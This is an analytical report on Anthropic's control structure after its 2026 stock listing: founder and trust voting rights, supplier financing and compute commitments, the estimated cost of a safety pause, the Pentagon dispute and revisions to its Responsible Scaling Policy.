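A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. Amazon cannot vote its shares, but it could therefore create a new voting shareholder by selling them. All the shares Anthropic sold privately alongside the listing were also Class N. Zinner names the buyers as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, most of which already supply Anthropic directly or indirectly. Anthropic also gave roughly 5% of the company, as 847 million Class N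 shares, to a Public Benefit Fund it had set up.

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, but Anthropic told the technology site The Next Web that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

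The founders in the LLC decide by majority how to cast the share's votes. If they cannot reach a majority, the votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, who then determine the outcome. Investors therefore have their best chance of winning a general vote when the founders are deadlocked.

### The voting arithmetic

The next table shows ownership and control separately. The percentages for Amazon and Google are from the final prospectus. They were slightly diluted afterward, when the banks that managed the listing sold extra shares.

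| Holder | Share of the company | Share of the general vote | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None | None |
| Founder LLC | None | 50.1% | Three of seven |
| Trust | None | None | Four of seven |
| Class A shareholders together | About two-thirds | 49.9% | None, unless the founders are deadlocked |

The founders also personally own about 240 million Class A shares each. If the Public Benefit Fund's shares are 5% of the company, Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, and the seven founders own roughly 10% of them. These personal shares are about 15% of Class A and add 7 or 8 percentage points to the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. The founders could lose most of those personal votes and still win every general vote they agreed on.

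The founders' 50.1% of the general vote does more to limit Amazon's and Google's influence than the two companies' lack of votes does. If both sold their entire stakes to outsiders and the shares became Class A, the buyers would own 28% of the company but have about 15% of the general vote. Anthropic can also sell any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. It warns Class A investors in its registration statement that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

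The trust's four seats give it a one-vote majority on the board. If the three directors elected by the founders oppose a delay, the founders need to persuade only one of the trust's four directors to oppose it too. Suppose each of those four decides independently and has a 90% chance of supporting the delay. The chance that all four support it is then only about 66%. In practice directors talk to each other, so their votes are not independent, but the trust's majority is still only one vote.

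Zinner notes that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. Whoever can withhold that approval could keep the seat vacant, leaving the trust with three directors and producing the same three-to-three split as in the summer of 2026.

Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. The trust's four directors can block either at the board if they vote together, and the founders can block either in the shareholder vote. Neither group can therefore sell Anthropic through this process over the other's objection. Amazon and Google together cannot force or prevent a sale by voting.

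Popular AI points out that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can stop a model's release only by persuading or replacing its directors. Press accounts have sometimes made the trust sound more powerful than this. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, it can stop company decisions.

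The founders also have some access to the process for choosing trustees. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote but must first notify the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. Such a company does not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. In that role, she cannot veto a new trustee, but she can object before the trustees vote.

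### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The agreements governing the trust and the Founder LLC became public with the registration statement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, identifies them as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Mowshowitz does not give the percentage of either group that must agree, so the exact vote needed to amend or end the trust remains uncertain.

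The founders cannot elect or remove the trust's directors through a general vote, no matter how many other shareholders agree with them. They also could not easily abolish Class T by changing the charter, since the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change. They would need a special procedure, and a Class E vote is an obvious candidate because Anthropic created that class to vote on a few limited matters.

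Earlier reports suggested a slightly different role for employees. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If employees only add their consent to the founders', they can protect the trust but never defeat the founders. Breaking ties between the founders and the trust would also let them side with the trust and help it win a dispute it might otherwise lose. Mowshowitz's conclusion is compatible with both arrangements.

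Employees' consent is a meaningful check only if they are willing to withhold it. OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's founders run the company, know the staff and control most of what employees hear about a dispute. Many employees also own shares and would lose money from a long delay. But researchers who had seen an alarming test result might support trustees who wanted to act on it. Some AI company staff have called for slower development. The trustees would need to make their case to the employees before the founders did.

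An employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E stock, according to Rijo, and therefore the votes that come with it. A rival could still hire away hundreds of Anthropic's researchers, as larger companies have done at other labs, but it could not use their votes to end the trust. The employees who stayed would make that decision.

Ending the trust is a much bigger step than reversing one of its decisions. The founders would have to hold a vote among thousands of employees, probably in public, over what might be a two-month delay. They would be unlikely to do this for a minor disagreement. But they might not need a vote, because trustees who expected to lose one could give way beforehand. The bargaining model applies to founders as well as investors, and a trust that never faces an override vote could be secure or could be giving way to avoid one.

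Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. It told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions if someone not bound by the mission acquires the share. That would protect the wording of the mission, but the new holder would choose most of the directors who interpret it.

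### When fewer than three founders remain

The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, control becomes more concentrated as founders leave, with the number who must agree falling from four of seven to two of three. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can also give away 98% of their Anthropic shares without losing a say in the LLC. If all seven did so, four founders owning about 0.1% of the company could decide a general vote.

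Any one of the last three founders could end the arrangement by leaving. A founder who disagreed with the other two would lose every vote inside the LLC but could threaten to resign and end the founders' majority. This is the same hold-up problem that arises when a supplier can threaten to withhold chips.

Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. The change would be gradual because the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. If one of the three shareholder seats came up each year, an investor with a majority of Class A votes would need three annual elections to fill them all, and would still have chosen only three of the seven directors.

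Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. That seems right, provided the trustees keep all four of their seats filled and their directors vote together. The trustees would also be more secure if the override requires the founders' consent through Class F, since nobody could then give it. Amazon and Google would still have no votes, but a sale of their shares would matter more than it does now, because the buyers in the earlier example would have about 30% of the votes for the three shareholder seats instead of 15% of the general vote.

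### What investors lost, and who gained it

Investors gave up several powers between 2023 and the listing, though not all of these passed to the founders.

| Power | Before | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Electing a director for preferred shareholders | Preferred shareholders | Gone as a separate right; the founders control the general vote for three seats |
| Approving matters on the secret list | The investors' director, or 61% of the board | Already gone from the charter by September 2026 |
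| Deciding general shareholder votes | The voting shareholders together | The founders, unless they are deadlocked |
| Overruling the trust | A supermajority of voting shareholders | The founders with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Voting by Amazon and Google | None | None |

When a company goes public, venture investors usually give up their special rights, as in the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, but keep their votes as ordinary shareholders. At Anthropic, investors lost their special protections, and the founders received the majority of ordinary votes.

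The change probably made little difference to the cloud companies' formal control. They had no votes before and still have none, and their influence depends mainly on supply and financing contracts, which the listing left in place. Venture investors lost much more control but gained a public market for their shares, which may be why they accepted the founders' class.

This has made Anthropic less vulnerable to a shareholder revolt, but it has made safety decisions more secure only if the founders are more cautious than the investors they replaced.

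### The founders' own money

The founders are also investors. Each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If a delay took 1% off Anthropic's value, each founder would lose about $200 million on paper. The trustees would lose nothing, which is why Anthropic gave them control of the board.

The founders reply that each of them has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. A founder who kept the remaining 20% would have about $4 billion in shares and would lose $40 million from the same delay. Even before any gifts, the founders' interests differ from those of outside investors. Together they own about as much of Anthropic as the founder in the earlier delayed-release example, who would lose only $8 million by waiting. Giving away 80% of the shares would reduce that loss to $1.6 million.

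But a founder who has pledged shares still owns them until they are transferred. A founder who has chosen a cause for the money may also mind losing the charity's $160 million as much as their own $40 million. The OpenAI Foundation has the same difficulty.

The founders can also give away shares without giving away votes. They keep the Class F share, and Rijo reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities. The founders can therefore keep control of the general vote even if their pledges reduce their financial interest to a small fraction of the company. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, a founder's share of the cash (θ) falls, so the private benefit (B) counts for more.

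That helps if B is mostly a wish to prevent harm. But B could also be the satisfaction of leading the industry, or a sincere belief that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's registration statement describes a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a danger of losing to rivals if the plan fails. A founder who believes this has a reason to oppose a delay regardless of what their shares are worth, and giving 80% of them to charity would not remove that reason.

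## Anthropic's contracts with the companies that supply its computing power

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, own more than a quarter of the company and have promised it more money on certain conditions, but they cannot vote on who runs it. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, it published its financing agreements with both companies and with the chip company Broadcom. The agreements let these suppliers withhold money in several ways. But the listing left Anthropic with so much cash that its fixed bills and need for chips probably put more pressure on its safety decisions than the financing conditions do.

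### $900 billion of commitments

By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion, payments will rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030.

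The next table shows four of the largest supply contracts. The amounts and dates for the three cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The terms for SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
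| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or in part for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

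Anthropic owes the three minimums whether or not it uses the computers. These minimums are many times larger than the commitments Anthropic reportedly had when the FTC studied these partnerships.

A cloud company with a guaranteed minimum payment loses much less from a delayed model than one that charges by use, because the lab must pay for computers even when they are idle. These contracts may therefore give Amazon and Google less reason to object to a safety delay, while making the delay more expensive for Anthropic. The suppliers would still lose some income, because they collect fees when they sell Anthropic's Claude models to their own customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

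*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion in commitments may never come due, either because someone has a right to end the contract or because the supplier first needs finance, a building or a permit. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by September 2027, so cancelling these contracts would do little to reduce its payments before then.

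Anthropic can afford the $70.7 billion due next year. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the listing raised about $117 billion more after costs. The total, roughly $249 billion, is three and a half times the amount due. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of unused bank credit. Mowshowitz points out that it has spent very little of the money it has raised from investors.

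### Money that depends on conditions

Four suppliers have promised Anthropic financing that it has not yet received.

| Supplier | Still available after the listing | Who can hold it back, and when | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Google can defer money tied to revenue targets | The targets |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Amazon owes nothing until agreed computing capacity is in place | The amount of capacity |
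| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | AMD owes nothing more until enough of its chips are delivered and running | The contract, which is not among the published exhibits |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion, for chip rent only | Certain defaults by Anthropic limit its use of the money | Chip prices |

Google's terms bear most directly on safety decisions. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. Part of that money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and holding back a model can reduce revenue. Anthropic reports that it has always exceeded the revenue targets, but it redacted them in the published agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue it could lose before missing one.

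Rijo explains that US rules let a company withhold terms it treats as confidential and not material. The targets could matter to a board deciding whether to delay a model, though Anthropic may be right that they hardly matter to someone deciding whether to buy its shares.

Google's funding of Anthropic also depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies. A dispute with one of those suppliers might therefore delay Google's money, even if Google had no complaint.

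Amazon's instalments depend on milestones for computing capacity. Zinner says Anthropic must meet these milestones, but according to Amazon's quarterly report, as summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon meets them by delivering the capacity. If Amazon's version is right, Anthropic could lose money because Amazon finishes a data centre late, but not because Anthropic delays a model. The offer expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

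The agreement also limits Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%. These limits don't protect Anthropic much, because each investor can waive its own. Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing, so it seems to have waived its limit.

Amazon had another right that could have helped it in a dispute. It held $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they came due it could recover the money by withholding payments it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Anthropic would have received less cash from Amazon without agreeing to the timing. Amazon's loans converted into shares at the listing, which probably ended this right for those loans. A future instalment could remain a loan if the cap prevented Amazon from taking shares.

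According to *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, agreed in July to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic installs two gigawatts of AMD's chips, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. The investment also depends on pricing, financing and purchase terms. Anthropic could miss a milestone if it put off installing the chips, for example because it decided to train a large model later than planned, but not just by delaying the release of a finished model.

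### Broadcom as landlord and lender

Broadcom turns Google's designs for AI chips, called TPUs, into chips that a factory can make, and then leases equipment to Anthropic. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL, values one five-year lease at $125.2 billion. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts all the Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion.

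Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, but it receives no cash from them to spend on anything else. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, so if Anthropic goes a long time without paying rent in cash, Broadcom could become a larger shareholder.

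Anthropic warned investors that certain failures to pay or perform could make much of the remaining rent due at once and limit its ability to cover that rent with notes. It has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

A safety delay is not in itself a failure to pay, so the penalties give Broadcom no obvious way to object to one as long as Anthropic can pay the rent. Anthropic nevertheless acknowledged "potential conflicts of interest" in relying on Broadcom for both equipment and financing, because Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect how much computing power Anthropic gets.

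### The share sale to suppliers

Seven companies bought non-voting shares privately alongside the public offering. They paid $26 billion in total, including about $10 billion from Google, $2.5 billion from AMD and about $1 billion from Broadcom.

Google and AMD had already promised most of this money. Zinner explains that Google's payment reduced its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion, and that AMD's payment counted towards its $5 billion commitment. Anthropic therefore received in cash $12.5 billion that had been conditional. Neither company can now withhold that money, whatever happens to Anthropic's revenue or the installation of AMD's chips.

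The sale also meant that these suppliers would lose more if a delay lowered the share price or if they did anything that damaged Anthropic.

### What a two-quarter safety pause would cost

Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw in its most capable model, withdraws it and holds back the next one for six months. Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and the $70.7 billion of payments due over twelve months are real figures. The rest of the example rests on these assumptions:

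- Without the pause, revenue would stay at $17.0 billion a quarter.
- The pause cuts revenue by 30% for two quarters.
- The $70.7 billion falls due evenly, at $17.7 billion a quarter.
- Other costs are $6 billion a quarter, close to the third-quarter figure once a non-cash charge for donations is left out.
- Google's secret target is $60 billion of revenue over twelve months.

| Billions of dollars | Ordinary quarter | Quarter during the pause |
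|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 11.9 |
| Payments already committed | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Other costs | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Shortfall | 6.7 | 11.8 |

The example shows a loss even in an ordinary quarter because Anthropic ordered computing power for expected growth that the example leaves out. The pause adds $5.1 billion to the shortfall each quarter, or $10.2 billion over two quarters. The combined shortfall of $23.6 billion is less than a tenth of Anthropic's $249 billion, so Anthropic could pay every bill without borrowing from Broadcom.

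But Anthropic would miss Google's target. Its revenue over the previous twelve months would fall from $68 billion to $62.9 billion after the first quarter of the pause and to $57.8 billion after the second. It would stay there for two more quarters, because the total would still include both weak quarters, so Anthropic would still be below the target six months after returning to normal. Google could defer up to $10 billion during that time, equal to about 4% of Anthropic's cash and investments. A board that cared about the flaw would be unlikely to end the pause to avoid that deferral.

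Amazon's instalments would probably arrive on schedule if Amazon kept building. If Anthropic postponed installing AMD's chips to save money, AMD's remaining $2.5 billion would arrive later, bringing the total delayed funding to $12.5 billion. Anthropic could also cover that amount from its own cash.

The outcome would be worse if Anthropic had already spent most of its cash. If it had to pay $10 billion of Broadcom's rent with notes and left them unpaid for three years, it would owe about $13.1 billion at 9% interest, or about $14.7 billion at 13%. If it could not use the notes, it would have to find the $10 billion elsewhere or risk having much of the remaining rent fall due.

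Anthropic also risks losing customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's long commitments with customers who can leave at any time. If a tenth of its usual revenue never came back after the pause, Anthropic would lose another $1.7 billion a quarter, and after six quarters this additional loss would equal what it lost during the pause. Competitors might lose customers just as quickly if a similar flaw turned up in their models.

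A pause in 2029 would probably cost more. By then, Anthropic's commitments would average about $29 billion a quarter, so it would need much higher revenue to keep operating. If revenue had doubled, the same 30% cut would cost $20.4 billion over two quarters. Anthropic can afford a long pause for now with the cash from the listing, but it plans to spend most of that money on more computing power.

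### Who could cut off the chips

Withholding $10 billion would hurt Anthropic less than withholding the computers it uses every day. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, cites a survey in which 62% of companies using Claude had hit usage limits that slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. With so little spare capacity, Anthropic would struggle to cope with the loss of a large supplier.

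SpaceXAI has the clearest right to stop supplying Anthropic. After the initial periods of their contracts, either company can end them on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Musk's companies also develop Grok, a competing chatbot. At full delivery, the contracts will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so losing this supply would be serious.

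SpaceXAI could withdraw the first part of this capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May, when Anthropic may not yet have replaced it. Anthropic intends to replace expensive short-term computing with long-term capacity, but it expects the new TPUs it ordered from Google and Broadcom to start running only in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026), and some smaller suppliers may never deliver. According to Patience, Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a building, and up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found.

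SpaceX has its own reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this was Anthropic. The right to cancel also helps Anthropic, which could use it to cut costs during a long pause. However, Anthropic would save nothing for the first 90 days, and it would need to find other chips before it could serve as many customers again.

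Amazon, Google and Microsoft have multi-year contracts with Anthropic. If one of them refused to honour its contract without good reason, it would presumably commit a breach serious enough to let Anthropic leave. Amazon would then lose what remained of $110 billion in guaranteed payments. The supply contracts are not among the exhibits that Rijo lists, though, so outsiders can't check whether a cloud company could lawfully suspend service in some circumstances, such as after a late payment.

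Amazon would lose even more as a shareholder. At the offer price of $83, its stake was worth roughly $200 billion. If a safety pause took 2% off Anthropic's value and a cut in Amazon's supply took off 10%, Amazon would lose $4 billion from the pause and $20 billion from the cut. In the bargaining model, a threat to cut supply would not be credible unless Amazon expected it to prevent several later pauses as well.

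Slower service is harder to rule out. A cloud company could deliver new machines a few weeks late, or give another customer priority when chips were scarce, without openly breaching its contract or lowering Anthropic's share price. Anthropic might not be able to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

### How far Anthropic can switch

Anthropic buys more kinds of chips than most labs do. Rijo quotes Anthropic describing chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that it can move work between them. FTC staff had warned that a lab would need to rewrite software before changing chips, and Anthropic seems to have done much of that rewriting already. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this variety gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has.

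Using several suppliers protects Anthropic, but Patience points out that it gives the large cloud companies, which own most of the capacity, considerable influence over its costs. Having several suppliers would also help little in a general chip shortage.

Google owns the design and software of its TPU chips, and TSMC makes them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. Anthropic can rent TPUs from Broadcom instead of Google's cloud, but it would still depend on Google for the software that runs them.

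Leasing has one advantage over the cloud because Anthropic places some leased chips in data centres dedicated to its own use, which should make them harder to switch off than an account on a cloud company's shared machines. But this requires a long commitment, with some obligations lasting until 2045. Anthropic has reason to want short contracts in case it needs to slow down, but also long ones if it is worried about a supplier.

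The suppliers depend on Anthropic too. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. KSL reports that Anthropic will probably become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Broadcom is also supporting a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic. Broadcom may therefore lose money if Anthropic can't pay. Suppliers in this position are more likely to renegotiate payments than to enforce the harshest terms of their contracts.

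The suppliers have real contractual rights, but Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to press Anthropic. No public evidence shows a supplier using them over a safety decision. Some had little opportunity to do so, because Anthropic had drawn none of Google's conditional $20 billion by 30 June and, in October, did not expect to issue any Broadcom notes before the listing. The published terms also don't show what suppliers say in private, or how often Anthropic's managers think about the next payment when they plan a safety test. Even *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings, found only four of eighteen business relationships named on both sides. Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai, for example, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company.

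## Three Anthropic safety decisions in 2026 and what investors did

Anthropic made three decisions in early 2026 that gave its investors and suppliers a reason to use their influence. In February it refused to let the US military use its Claude models without restrictions. The same week, it dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. In April it withheld Mythos, a powerful new model, from the general public. Several news reports describe how investors responded to the first decision, but there is very little evidence about their part in the other two.

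### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, which it did through Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their models, but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the dispute to at least early December 2025, after a tense meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael.

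Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians. It also objects to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

The Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national defence. On 26 February Amodei rejected the Pentagon's demands. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions.

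According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the next day President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Anthropic answered that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and that it would sue.

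*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) puts the contract at about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The ban on contractors could have cost far more. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $19 billion, around 80% of it from businesses. If a fifth of that business revenue came from companies with defence contracts, and all of them left, Anthropic would lose about $3 billion a year, or 15 times the value of the contract.

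The ban also threatened Anthropic's access to computing power, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If contractors could not do business with Anthropic, they could not rent it chips. The ban might therefore have forced these companies to stop supplying Anthropic when they did not want to.

The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

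### What the courts decided

The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

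Anthropic did less well in Washington, where an appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from defence work.

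The two courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. But the government clearly put Anthropic under pressure, since it announced its threats and carried out two of them.

### What investors did about the dispute

More than 200 investors had over $60 billion at stake in Anthropic, half of it raised in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). They acted mostly in private, and the best account of what they did is Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which relies on seven unnamed sources.

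| Investor | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No statement of its own, but it belongs to a trade group that wrote to Hegseth | Chief executive Andy Jassy discussed the dispute with Amodei, and declined to take Anthropic's side when it came up in a meeting with Hegseth |
| Nvidia | Belongs to the same trade group | Not described in detail |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq, two venture capital firms | Silent | Contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors |
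| Some unnamed investors | Silent | Asked contacts in the Trump administration to calm the dispute |

In its letter, the trade group expressed concern about using the designation in "a procurement dispute" but did not name Anthropic. OpenAI, a competitor that had just made its own deal with the Pentagon, was more outspoken than most of Anthropic's backers. One of its policy staff said publicly that OpenAI was working to have the designation removed.

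The report that Jassy refused to defend Anthropic is second-hand, from two people briefed on the meeting. Amazon also had divided interests. It had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, the largest user of Amazon's AI chips, but the Pentagon was also a customer. A strategic investor may stay out of a lab's dispute to protect its other business, without wanting the lab to lose.

Investors' silence is weak evidence of disapproval. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence.

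Investors who talked to the company offered support and said they wanted a settlement. Reuters reports that the discussions focused on avoiding a ban that would stop all Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic's products. That differs from persuading Anthropic to drop its exceptions, though dropping them would have been the quickest way to avoid the ban. Some investors were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

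The investors also disagreed about whether Anthropic's position was right. Mathews interviewed six people who had invested in the company. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with its position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about what America's adversaries were doing. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing and would gain more supporters than it lost in contracts. None of the three represents a large shareholder such as Amazon, whose opinion would carry far more weight.

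### Did Anthropic change its position?

In his statement of 5 March, Amodei kept both exceptions. He also apologised for the tone of an internal post that had leaked to the press the day before, and offered to supply the military at nominal cost while it moved to other models. There is no public sign that Anthropic has dropped either exception since.

Investors had complained about Amodei's manner, and his apology is the only visible change that matches what they wanted. But he would probably have apologised without their prompting, because the leak had embarrassed Anthropic while it was still negotiating.

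Under the three-part test, Amazon had a right to raise concerns with Anthropic's management and advise on them. Jassy's conversation with Amodei may have put some pressure on Amodei, because Amazon supplied much of Anthropic's computing power. Nobody has reported a threat or a request to give up an exception. The decision did not change, and Google bought more of Anthropic's shares that March despite the dispute.

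The founders' own judgement explains the refusal best. Anthropic was under pressure to agree, both from the government's threats and from competition with OpenAI, which was ready to take its place. Amodei refused before anyone could know that Claude would become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store within days. He might still have calculated that resistance was good for business, but Anthropic argued in court that the ban could cost it billions, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports.

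Anthropic's staff may have made it easier for the company to hold out. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not appear to give in without alienating a core group of employees and customers. At OpenAI in 2023, the threat of losing the staff had forced the board to reverse its decision to remove Sam Altman. At Anthropic, the same risk gave the company a reason not to give in, and investors who understood this had less reason to ask it to.

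### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, two days before Amodei's refusal. The policy, introduced in 2023, was the first voluntary framework of its kind for managing catastrophic risks. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this promise always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about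 to pass, the same danger level without equivalent protection.

The general promise is now gone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July, keeps a commitment to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could do the work of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary, unless it loses its lead.
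- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before it continues.

In the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a delay but has not promised one. The company did not weaken its existing safeguards, but it now recommends that the whole industry protect models against theft by foreign governments, instead of committing to do so alone.

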